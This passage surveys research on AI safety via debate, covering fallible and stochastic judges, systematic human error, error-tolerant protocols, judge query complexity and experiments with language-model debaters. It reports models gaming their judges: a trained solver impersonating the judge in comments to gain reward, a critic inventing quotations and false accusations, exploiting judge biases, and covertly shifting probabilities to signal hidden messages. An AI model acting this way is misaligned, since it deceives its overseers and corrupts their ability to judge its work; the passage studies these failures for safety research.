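In the protocol of Li and colleagues, a single defeat proves that Alice lied, because the theorem assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also model the judge in prover-estimator debate as a fixed list of correct yes-or-no answers. Real judges make both random and systematic errors. A random error, such as a tired judge misreading a passage, tends to disappear when someone asks again. A systematic error recurs every time because it comes from a false belief or bias, which other judges may share. Theorists know how to deal with random errors, though doing so sometimes takes enormous resources, but they have far fewer ways to deal with systematic ones.

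### One wrong answer in twenty

Li and colleagues do not work out how a fallible judge would affect their protocol, so the following calculation is not theirs. It uses the argument with three levels of two-thirds majorities, where a false claim puts a false answer in front of the judge at least once in 64 debates. It assumes that the judge answers wrongly 5% of the time, at random.

An honest Alice always gives the judge a true answer, so she loses 5% of her debates. A lying Alice who tells as few lies as possible gives a false answer in one of every 64 debates, and she loses 95% of the debates where she lies. Her answer is true in the other 63, and she loses 5% of those, so she loses 6.4% overall.

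A single loss therefore doesn't prove that Alice is lying. An honest Alice would lose about 15 of the 293 debates that were enough with a perfect judge, and her chance of losing none is about three in ten million. The judge has to compare loss rates instead. Distinguishing an honest Alice, who loses 5% of debates, from a liar, who loses 6.4%, with 99% reliability takes about 5,900 debates. The honest Alice would lose about 295 of these and the liar about 378.

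The number of debates also grows faster with a fallible judge. It is proportional to 64 squared, rather than to 64 as with a perfect judge. For the fragile argument in which only 50 of 99 studies agree at each level, the total rises from about 576,000 debates to about 20 billion.

Fewer judgments are needed if nine people answer the last question of each debate and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about one question in 30,000. An honest Alice then wins all 293 debates 99% of the time, and a liar loses at least one 99% of the time. The whole procedure takes 2,637 judgments.

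### A judge whose answers vary

Careful people disagree on many questions, and a majority vote would hide the disagreement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore model a judgment as the answer of a randomly chosen person. Theorists call such a judge a stochastic oracle. If three quarters of people would say that a study has a clear flaw, Alice should report 75%.

Their version of doubly-efficient debate for this judge uses the joint draws from the example of the rising price. Alice states a probability for each entry in her record, given the earlier entries it depends on. She and Bob then draw the entry together, using fresh copies of each other to keep their random numbers independent. If Bob stops the debate to challenge her probability for the judge's answer to a question, the verifier puts that question to many people. Alice loses if the proportion who say "yes" is too far from her probability,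 and otherwise she wins. If Bob never stops the debate, the verifier accepts the final entry as the answer.

Alice can get every probability slightly wrong without being caught, and over a long computation those errors might add up to a wrong result. The theorem therefore covers only computations whose result is not too sensitive to them. A computation M is K-Lipschitz at a judge O if, for every other judge O′ and every input x,

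|P[M gives "yes" on x with O] − P[M gives "yes" on x with O′]| < K · max |P[O says "yes" to z] − P[O′ says "yes" to z]|

where the maximum is over all questions z. If no answer's probability changes by more than one percentage point, the result's probability changes by less than K points.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast averages with parity. K is about 1 for a computation that picks one of 1,000 answers at random and reports it. If the computation instead reports whether the number of "yes" answers is odd, a 0.1% chance of reversing each answer makes the report wrong 43% of the time, so K is at least 432. They consider it almost meaningless to ask people for such a result, since one person's mistake reverses it.

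For a K-Lipschitz computation, the theorem gives the honest side at least a 60% chance of winning, which repetition can raise. When judges vary, "a constant number of queries" means that the number of human judgments grows in proportion to K² but does not depend on the length of the computation.

### Twenty million judgments

The constant is very large. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set d to 150K, rounded up, and have the verifier collect 192 · d² · log 100 judgments of the disputed question. The logarithm must be natural, making log 100 about 4.6, because only the natural logarithm gives the error bounds stated in their proof. For K = 1, d is 150 and one dispute takes about 19.9 million judgments. For K = 4, it takes about 318 million.

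The number is so high because the verifier has to measure public opinion very precisely. Alice loses if her figure differs from the measured proportion by 1/600 or more. In the caffeine review, if she says 75% of people would find a study clearly flawed, she loses unless the measured proportion is between about 74.8% and 75.2%. An ordinary opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and halving the margin takes four times as many people.

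Part of this count comes from slack in the proof. Replacing 150 with 15 throughout would reduce the count to about 199,000 and still give the honest side at least a 54% chance of winning when K = 1. But the caffeine review needs only 1,200 judgments in total, so the researcher would do better to have people make all of them. With either constant, the protocol saves human effort in a disputed debate only if the task needs far more than 1,200 judgments.

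A dispute arises only when Bob stops the debate, so in practice most debates might need no human judgments. Training may not need to settle every dispute either. In prover-estimator debate, the judge gives one answer, which settles the last bet. This rewards accurate probabilities on average but doesn't establish whether any particular probability was right.

The debaters need even greater precision than the verifier. In the proof, an honest Alice estimates each probability to within 1/1,200 by simulating the judge repeatedly. For a computation of a million steps, she needs about 80 million simulated answers per step. A language model that could state the probability directly would avoid the simulations, but it would still have to forecast human opinion to within a tenth of a percentage point.

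*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* contains a Lean-checked proof that the protocol is correct. It measures computation only by the number of questions to the judge, and it takes random numbers from an outside source instead of from the debaters. Its constants differ from the paper's, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise anyone unsure to trust the formalised ones. Lean cannot check whether people resemble the judge in the theorem, whose answers are all independent, even when the verifier repeats a question.

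### The same wrong answer every time

A stochastic oracle cannot be wrong, because the proportion of people who say "yes" defines the correct figure. If three quarters of people mistake a sound study for a flawed one, Alice has to say that 75% would call it flawed, and collecting twenty million judgments would only confirm that figure. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the aim as giving models the same incentives as unlimited human judgment would.

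The panel of nine fails if its members share even a few mistakes. Suppose that each member is wrong 5% of the time, but that on 1% of questions they are all wrong in the same way. The panel removes nearly all the other errors but is still wrong on that 1%. If 1% of debates reach such a question, an honest Alice has about a 95% chance of losing at least one of 293 debates. Votes among pieces of evidence have the same weakness, and *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* points out that nobody can establish that the pieces are independent by questioning the judge.

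Alice never loses at the last step if she predicts the judge's mistakes and gives the same answers. These shared mistakes do less damage to the conclusion if they are scattered. If the argument is stable and the mistakes fall at random, the votes above them usually still come out right. But mistakes can also cluster. In the argument with three levels of 99 parts, 17 wrong answers out of 99 are enough to reverse a two-thirds majority at each level. Reversing the conclusion therefore takes 17³, or 4,913, wrong answers among the 970,299 bottom questions, so a judge who is right about 99.5% of them can still support a false conclusion.

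Alice can partly control where the mistakes fall, because she decides how to split each claim. If some ways of splitting a claim lead to questions that people get wrong in her favor, training will reward her for using them, even if she doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Similarly, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that when AI systems do safety research, optimization concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls the exploitation of a judge's biases "judge hacking". Bob can point out what Alice is doing, but, as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes, exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognizes it as one.

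Developers can sometimes write a rule against a weakness they know about, but they can't write one against mistakes nobody has noticed. In Brown-Cohen and Kenton's experiments on competition mathematics, the judge model had instructions to reject any solution that relied on an advanced outside result without proving it, because Alice might cite theorems that do not exist.

Robust computations can tolerate some unnoticed mistakes. Suppose a conclusion stays the same when up to 5% of the answers are wrong, as in the single-prover protocols of Chen and colleagues, and people are wrong about at most 2% of the questions. To support a false conclusion, a prover has to list wrong answers to more than 5% of the questions, so its list differs from people's answers on more than 3%. About 99 random checks then expose the lie with 95% probability, compared with about 60 if people were always right. An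 honest prover still has to predict the human mistakes to pass the checks.

### Letting Bob assume the worst

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate could work with a judge who gives wrong answers on a limited set of questions. Irving sketched a way to make debate work with such a judge in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025).

Irving starts from a full evaluation that would be safe if people never made mistakes. He then assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. He wants an assumption about people that is plausible in advance, testable by experiment, and usable in a proof.

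In the modified debate, Bob chooses a rule that marks up to a fraction ε of all questions as ones people might get wrong. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive any set of errors within that limit.

Suppose ε is 10% and each question is whether one of 99 studies supports a finding. If 66 do, Bob can mark nine of them, but he would need to mark 17 to overturn the majority, so Alice wins. If the claim is instead that all 5,000 passages of a contract are sound, he needs to mark only one to overturn it.

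Bob's rule covers far too many questions to write down. Irving suggests taking a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate, after Bob has seen the debate's question. The verifier can ask Cliff whether he rejects a given question, and resets him each time so that he cannot adapt to earlier questions. To enforce the limit, the verifier also asks Cliff about a random sample of questions. This takes no human time, because only Cliff has to answer.

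But Cliff has to work out in advance which errors could matter anywhere in the debate. Irving would prefer to build up the rule as the debate proceeds, but he does not know how, because different branches may contain overlapping questions. He also has only an intuition that something useful remains true when the debaters have limited computing power, and he says he is not confident in it.

### A fraction of which questions?

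The proposal depends on which questions count towards ε. One option is to count the questions that people normally receive. Suppose that lawyers receive a million different questions a year and get 1% of them wrong. Bob can then mark 10,000 questions, which is enough to cover every passage of a 5,000-passage contract, so Alice could not win a debate about that contract however good her argument was.

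Wei Dai, a commenter on Irving's post, raised this problem with a more abstract example, in which the debate is about whether a certain program ever halts and ε is a fraction of all programs. The answers that bear on this one program are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob can rewrite all of them.

The other option is to count the questions that trained debaters put to the judge. Bob's power is then in proportion to the debate, and developers can see these questions by watching the models. But people may be wrong about far more than 1% of them because, as Irving says, debaters might steer towards strange questions that lie almost entirely within the small fraction people normally get wrong. This option therefore makes Alice's task easier than the first does, but makes the assumption about people less plausible.

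Wei Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε when the right answers are unknown. Irving replied that for some questions, a larger team with more expertise and time can give more accurate answers, which developers could use to estimate how often ordinary judges are wrong. Otherwise, he suggested, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, and then reduce it a little. He admitted that this second method sets ε by what is competitive, not by what is safe.

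A single fraction may also be too simple to describe human error. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, observed that tiredness and haste tend to cause fairly random mistakes, while manipulation causes mistakes in a direction the manipulator can choose. If Alice's wording makes an error more likely, the error rate depends on the debate, so developers cannot measure it beforehand by asking people the same questions in neutral words.

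### The room that tolerance leaves

Because the stochastic protocol allows for random error, its verifier cannot penalize small differences between Alice's probabilities and people's answers, so Alice can use those differences for her own purposes.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, studied what an honest debater can do by choosing which evidence to present. In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, but one debater, Alice, also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. She can honestly establish the danger using evidence that also points to poor maintenance. The verdict is correct, but the debate may influence what the judge believes about the cause of the damage, which was not the question under debate.

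In the mathematical version, Alice signals a hidden "yes" or "no" by shifting every probability slightly in one direction or the other. As long as the shift is below 1/(16d), her chance of winning against an honest Bob stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the computation gives "yes". With d = 150, she can shift each probability by up to 1/2,400. The information conveyed is proportional to the number of steps times the square of the shift, so a shift of that size needs a debate of millions of steps to reveal much.

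Holland and colleagues propose that Bob should also be able to challenge a run of recent steps. Averaging over the run partly cancels random errors but leaves a constant shift. With a run of W steps, the verifier can detect a shift of 1/(d√W), so 256 steps are enough to detect a shift of 1/(16d). An Alice who shifts her figures by that much then wins at most one in 150 debates, while an unbiased Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time.

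The check requires more work from the verifier. If people had to judge each of the 256 steps as thoroughly as a single disputed one, they would need to make about five billion judgments. The check also detects only a persistent shift in the probabilities, so Alice can still choose among equally good answers.

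## How many rounds are needed and how much the judge must read

Even a judge who never makes a mistake needs time to follow a debate, and that time depends on how many turns the debaters take and how much of their writing the judge has to read. The number of turns doesn't determine the amount of reading. For example, when Alice writes out a million steps of checking a contract and Bob names one, the debate has two turns, and the lawyer judging it reads almost none of what Alice wrote.

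### What an extra turn buys

Suppose a van has to visit 30 clinics, and Alice names a route that she says is the shortest. There are more than 10³² possible routes, so the judge can't compare them all. But if a shorter one exists, Bob can name it in the second turn, and the judge only has to compare the lengths of two routes. Irving and colleagues similarly argue that two turns are enough to find the best holiday destination if the judge can rank any two.

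Now suppose floods may close any ten of the region's 200 roads. Alice says that a van from her chosen depot could still visit every clinic in a day. Bob names ten roads whose closure he thinks would make this impossible. If the debate ended there, the judge would have to search for a route that avoids all ten. A third turn lets Alice supply one, and the judge only has to check it. To spare the judge that search without a third turn, Alice would have to give a route in her first turn for each of about 22 quadrillion possible sets of closures.

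Each turn adds a "there is" or a "for every", so a debate with n turns reaches the nth level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that begins with NP. Theorists believe that each level is larger than the one below, but this is unproven, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

The number of turns a debate needs to decide questions in PSPACE grows with the size of the question, though sometimes slowly. Repeatedly halving a disputed calculation of a trillion steps until one step is left takes about 40 rounds, and doubling the calculation's length adds one more. But a debate that settles who would win a game of Go by playing it needs as many turns as the game has moves.

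Irving and colleagues also keep debates short by forbidding changes of subject. If Bob answers "Alaska" with "Bali" and Alice replies "Hawaii", she loses, because she has admitted that Bali beats Alaska. But the judge should not end a debate as soon as the answer seems clear. In the holiday example, the judge would have chosen Bali after the second turn and Alaska after the third, when Alice mentioned the passport.

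### Shorter games that need algebra

In Feige and Kilian's (1997) shorter games between opposed provers, the verifier sends each prover private questions, and neither prover sees what the other receives or answers. *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014) explains that a single round of questions and answers reaches exactly PSPACE. Polynomially many rounds reach exactly EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. The extra power depends on secrecy, since according to *Class Description*, an online catalogue of complexity classes, the game reaches only PSPACE if the provers can see the verifier's coin tosses.

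Kol and Raz show that more rounds can reduce communication in protocols for Boolean circuits, networks of logic gates that each combine two bits into one. A circuit's depth d is the length of its longest chain of gates. With r rounds, the parties exchange about d^(1/r) bits, multiplied by a power of the logarithm of the circuit's size. If the depth is a million, d^(1/r) is a million for one round, 1,000 for two and 100 for three.

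The verifier also needs one value of a polynomial that extends the circuit's input to a finite field, like J(37, 5) in the leaflet example. A verifier that knows the input can compute this value in little more time than it takes to read the input. But if the input consists of a lawyer's opinions on the 5,000 passages of a contract, the lawyer would first have to judge every passage.

Feige and Kilian's result for EXP relies on the algebra behind IP = PSPACE, as *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* notes. Only half of that result is known to hold when the judge has an oracle. *Class Description* states that the games never go beyond EXP, whatever the oracle, but it gives the equality with EXP only for judges without one. Another proof might avoid the algebra, but the existing one does not justify replacing a long debate before a human judge with a single round of private questions.

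### Walking down a circuit

*Debate is efficient with your time* measures the judge's work by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits the judge must read for the honest debater always to be able to win. The count includes bits read from both the question and the debate, but not anything the debaters write that the judge leaves unread. The judge can choose which bit to read next based on the bits already read.

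One way to save reading is to follow a single path through a circuit. Suppose a contract is acceptable if it meets this condition:

(the client can cancel OR the price is fixed) AND (the supplier has insurance OR the contract caps losses)

Alice says the contract fails and chooses the second bracket as the false one. Bob replies that the supplier has insurance. The judge reads both choices and checks whether the supplier is insured. If Alice is right, both statements in her bracket are false, so Bob has nothing true to point to. If she is wrong, each bracket contains a true statement that Bob can point to.

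In general, the judge reads one choice per level of the circuit and one bit of the question, for a total of depth + 1 bits. A circuit with 20 levels can combine about a million facts, but the judge reads only 21 bits, and the debaters also write very little. For a circuit with a million gates arranged in 1,000 levels, however, the judge would have to read 1,001 bits.

### A billion gates and 33 bits

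Cross-examination works better for deep circuits. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob gives the index of a gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads that index, the gate's value and the two input values, which total log₂ of the circuit's size plus 3 bits.

For a circuit with a billion gates, Bob's number takes about 30 bits, so the judge reads about 33 bits. Alice has to write a billion values. The table compares this with following one path.

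| Method for a billion-gate circuit | Turns | Bits written | Bits the judge reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| One path, 60 levels | 60 | 60 | 61 |
| One path, a million levels | 1 million | 1 million | 1,000,001 |
| Cross-examination, any depth | 2 | About 1 billion | 33 |

33 bits is about four typed characters, so a judge reading prose needs more than that. Suppose each step is a 20-word sentence that follows from two earlier ones. The judge then reads about 60 words out of 20 billion, plus the step's number. This works only if the three sentences make sense without the rest. In the iceberg debate, a word's meaning changed between steps, so the judge would also have needed to see the debater's earlier uses of it.

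### Why logarithmic reading reaches PSPACE

The paper's main theorem extends this saving to every problem that debate can settle:

PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}

DQC(f) is the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question f with n bits of input. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with a polynomial amount of advice, which may depend on the length of the input but not on its content.

To prove that little reading is enough, the paper adds cross-examination to the end of an ordinary debate. The debaters apply it to the algorithm that the judge would normally run on the transcript. If that computation has n² gates, the judge reads 2 log n + 3 bits.

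The converse relies on counting the places where the judge might look. A judge who reads ℓ bits can look in fewer than 2^ℓ places across all possible debates. The debaters can skip every turn that the judge would never look at. If ℓ grows only logarithmically, polynomially many turns remain, and a computation with polynomial memory can work out who wins, using the advice to determine where the judge would look.

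By the same count, if the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must read at least log n bits, because otherwise some bits could never affect the verdict. A judge who makes random choices and may be wrong a third of the time must still read at least log n − 3 bits, or 17 for a question of a million bits.

The paper's theorem guarantees that the number of queries is a multiple of log n, so its conclusion that such a question needs only about 20 queries, however complex the problem, is too optimistic. The judge reads 43 bits if checking the debate takes n² gates and 63 bits if it takes n³, both far fewer than a million.

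Judges may also have limited memory. *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) proves that a judge with a fixed amount of memory can settle every problem in P. Alice reports what several markers see as they move across the question, and the judge secretly follows one of them to check her reports. With ten markers, the judge has at least a 5% chance of catching a lie in each run, so 90 runs reduce the chance of missing it to below 1%. The judge still has to read each run as it goes by, so this saves memory but not reading.

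### Does the circuit bound still stand?

*Debate is efficient with your time* also connects debate to the old problem of proving lower bounds on circuit size. If a small circuit solves a problem, a debate can decide it with the judge reading few bits. Therefore, a proof that the judge must read at least log n + 6 bits for some problem in NP would also show that every circuit for that problem needs at least 8n gates. In February 2026, the paper reported that the best known lower bound for such problems was about 5n, so such a proof would have been a breakthrough.

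It still would be, despite the many AI-found proofs of that autumn. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (Wu and Wang, 2026) cites a new bound by OpenAI that grows faster than any fixed multiple of n, but the bound is for a problem in Eᴺᴾ, a larger class that allows exponential time and answers to NP questions. It comes from fast algorithms for counting a formula's solutions. OpenAI had used such an algorithm in October to refute the exponential-time hypothesis, as described in Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

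For problems in NP, the known lower bounds on general circuit size are linear. The 5n bound applies only to circuits without gates that test whether two bits differ. For circuits with all two-input gates, Li and Zhong (2026) give a bound of 3.1n in *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* and mention a preprint that raises it to 3.5n. Cross-examination works with all these gates, so proving that a judge must read log n + 5 bits would already give a new record of 4n.

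A human judge would hardly notice five or six extra bits, so this matters mainly to complexity theorists, as another way to look for circuit bounds.

### A small test of extra turns

The experiment in Irving and colleagues' 2018 paper gives some evidence about the number of turns, though it did not involve language. Two programs took turns revealing single pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, which acted as the judge. The judge was right 85.2% of the time with four pixels and 88.9% with six, compared with 48.2% and 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random.

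Two extra turns improved debate by 3.7 percentage points and random selection by 11.2. Both gains include the benefit of seeing more of the image, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of being able to reply. Debate with four pixels was far better than random selection with six, which suggests choosing the evidence well mattered more than adding turns.

*Debate is efficient with your time* leaves open whether debates between language models follow its logarithmic rule. The theory suggests that an extra turn should help when it saves the judge a difficult search, as the third turn does in the flood example. If the judge can already check the disputed point, another turn only adds reading.

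### Who does the work instead

The 33-bit result assumes that the judge makes no errors. If the judge reads each bit correctly 99.9% of the time, it reads all 33 correctly in about 97% of debates. Misreading one digit of Bob's number could send the judge to a sound gate and give Alice the win.

The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. For a billion-gate circuit, ordinary computers are enough, because each debater needs to evaluate the circuit only once. But reducing what the judge reads doesn't reduce the debaters' work on harder problems, such as finding perfect play in a long game.

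The theorem also does not limit the length of the transcript. A language model writing 100 words per second would need more than six years to write 20 billion words. Many copies could share the work, but Bob would still have to check the text.

Cross-examination can still work with a human judge because it ends at a step of the argument that a person can check. The judge has much less to read if Alice can write out the whole argument and Bob can find the bad step. A million-step argument about a contract may meet both conditions, but the search for a factor of RSA-2048 does not.

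## Whether language models play as the theorems assume

A lawyer can settle a debate about a million-step argument by reading a few sentences, provided that Bob names the bad step. The theorems assume that he will if he can. When Alice and Bob are language models, prompting or training has to produce that behaviour, and the theorems need three things from the players:

- Training finds the honest strategy, and the models stick to it.
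- Each debater tries to win every debate.
- Lying loses before the judge who will actually decide, who may be easy to fool.

OpenAI's physics debates of 2019 and 2020 tested people. Most experiments since 2023 have used language models as debaters, judges or both.

### Learning to play

Players of a zero-sum game can approach an equilibrium through repeated play if they keep their regret low. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by using the best single strategy in every game. If each player's regret averages 0.01 points per game, and both then play the average of their own past strategies, neither could gain more than 0.02 points per game by switching to another strategy.

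The simplest methods keep a separate weight for every strategy, which is impossible in a debate. Even a debater who picks each word of a 100-word speech from a list of ten has 10¹⁰⁰ possible speeches. Li and colleagues cite algorithms that Xinyi Chen and colleagues designed in 2023 for debate games with exponentially many strategies. These algorithms keep the work feasible for both the learners and the judge, but they rely on a subroutine that finds a good reply to the opponent's past play. With language models, reinforcement learning would have to find that reply, and nobody can guarantee that it would find the best one.

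Regret guarantees also usually cover the average of all the strategies used in training, but developers normally release the final model. In rock-paper-scissors, if a player cycles through the three moves, their average strategy is close to equilibrium, but anyone who knows their current move can beat it.

### Debates about a hidden text

The best-known experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The debaters can read the passage, but the judge sees only the parts they quote. The experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, where a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

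*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) used human debaters and judges. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without help, while model judges were right 76% and 48% of the time. Both kinds of judge did worse with a consultant than with a debate.

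*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic where the debaters had no hidden information. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on these tasks and did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

Consultancy can also be too easy to beat. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said the AI judge in one earlier experiment had believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If it did so whether or not the consultant was right, its accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing. Arnesen, Rein and Michael therefore used a better-calibrated judge in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), and trained a model to debate by playing against itself. As the debaters became better at winning, the judge became more accurate. Michael said consultancy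 showed no significant improvement of this kind.

These debates most resemble the 2018 experiment in which two programs revealed pixels of a handwritten digit. Both test whether competing debaters will show the judge the most useful evidence. But a judge with the passage and enough time could answer the question alone, so the results provide little information about tasks that are too hard for the judge even with all the evidence.

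### When the judge can see the whole task

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied tasks where the judge sees everything but is weaker than the debaters. One model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic, another copy of the same model, agrees or disagrees with the solution. After two rounds of speeches, the judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic, so no model has to argue for an answer it thinks is wrong.

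Elasky and colleagues measured accuracy with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. A judge therefore cannot get a high score by approving everything.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
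| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles itself, so a judge can benefit from a debate about problems it usually can't solve. In the three successful pairings, the critic mainly helped the judge reject wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

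In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also relied on the critic instead of checking for themselves. In a sample of its correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B had checked the solution 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is more accurate than the judge and the judge treats the criticism as a claim to check. But they tested only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so their data can't separate the effects of the two conditions from each other or from general ability.

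The verifier in a theorem is a program that always checks the disputed step, whereas a language model can skip the check and go along with whichever debater sounds right. However, the critic's best objections resembled the moves in the theorems. On programming problems, the critic could name an input on which the program fails, much as Bob names a bad step.

Another experiment suggests that the judge's weakness matters more in practice than in theory. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues compared debate with three other games in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one, using Elo ratings to measure the gap in ability. At a gap of 400 points, which in chess gives the stronger player an expected score of about 91%, they estimated that oversight succeeds about 52% of the time in debate and less than 14% in the other games. Elasky and colleagues note that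 success rates in all four games fell as the overseen model grew stronger. In the 2018 theorem, by contrast, making the debaters stronger never hurts the judge, because one of them is always right and plays perfectly.

### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) compares human and model judges on factual questions. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements about ten developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. In the experiments, 507 people across five conditions each judged one exchange. About half started with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed.

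The researchers also ran more than 40 experiments with model judges. The table shows how often judges chose the true statement before and after a debate. The models in the table had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before | After | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
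| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Accuracy among people who questioned a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, so debate seems to have helped in a way that one-sided advice did not. But the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing. Its percentages correspond to 92 people, so the final 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points. The experiment is good evidence that people in the debate group changed their minds in the right direction, but it does not establish that they ended up better than chance.

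Combining several people's answers after the debate helped more. When the researchers weighted each vote by the person's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The title's contrast is about improvement. All five commercial models were still more accurate than people after the debate, probably because they already knew many of the facts. The researchers told some models to hold a false belief about the topic, so that they would have something to correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro then went from 3.5% to 20.2% after a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These numbers are hard to interpret, because a model that sticks to its assigned belief may just be following instructions.

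The researchers also had panels of models discuss the debate before giving a final answer. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Discussion among copies of one judge can therefore make a shared mistake worse.

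### Training the debaters

Claude Opus 4.5 had no training in how to win these debates, so it had no chance to learn what persuades a particular judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues did train their debaters. A model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash played both sides in debates about competition mathematics, writing a solution as Alice and one critique as Bob. The critique was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six votes went to Alice, she earned 0.75 points and Bob 0.25. The judge did not change during training and had no access to the true answers.

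For comparison, the researchers trained Alice without Bob, using the same judge, and separately with the true answers as the reward. Her accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the true answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers.

A bigger difference appeared later in training. Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge, for example by impersonating the judge or an opponent in comments. By 30% of the way through training, she was doing this about 90% of the time. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak, which matters because developers who don't have the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

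Some of the delay may have come from slower learning, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained Alice.

The experiment also gives some evidence about equilibria. The researchers matched versions of Alice against versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training. Bob seemed to stop improving after about 25% of the training and Alice after about 40%, and there was no clear cycling. However, nearby versions of one model may all fail to find the same winning strategy, so stable results do not prove that the models reached an equilibrium.

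### Winning with a bad objection

Training did not make Bob honest. In most runs he was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but he received more reward when the judge voted against Alice, and by late in training he rarely conceded. He pointed out steps she had skipped and quibbled over the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by making it answer briefly and without reasoning first, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question. In early runs without a word limit, he wrote at great length and won almost every debate.

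Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think that unless developers restrict the players, debate training will probably teach them to fool the judge. They mention similar experiments by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

These bluffs would fail in doubly-efficient debate, because the verifier checks the step that Bob names. Here the judge ruled on the whole solution, so a confident false objection could win votes. The judge also had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, and a flawed solution can still reach the right answer. So even when Bob exposed a genuine error, the judge might have had to solve the problem itself.

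Another test rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whichever side that favoured. He learned this only slowly, but he learned to classify solutions himself reasonably well when the researchers rewarded him for that instead. He could often tell who was right but had trouble convincing the judge, which is a problem for the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

Bob's dishonesty may do little harm if developers use only Alice's solutions, since her accuracy improved even while he bluffed. His bluffing would matter more in a system that relies on his objections after training, as the 2023 proposal for doubly-efficient debate does.

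### Whether both sides try

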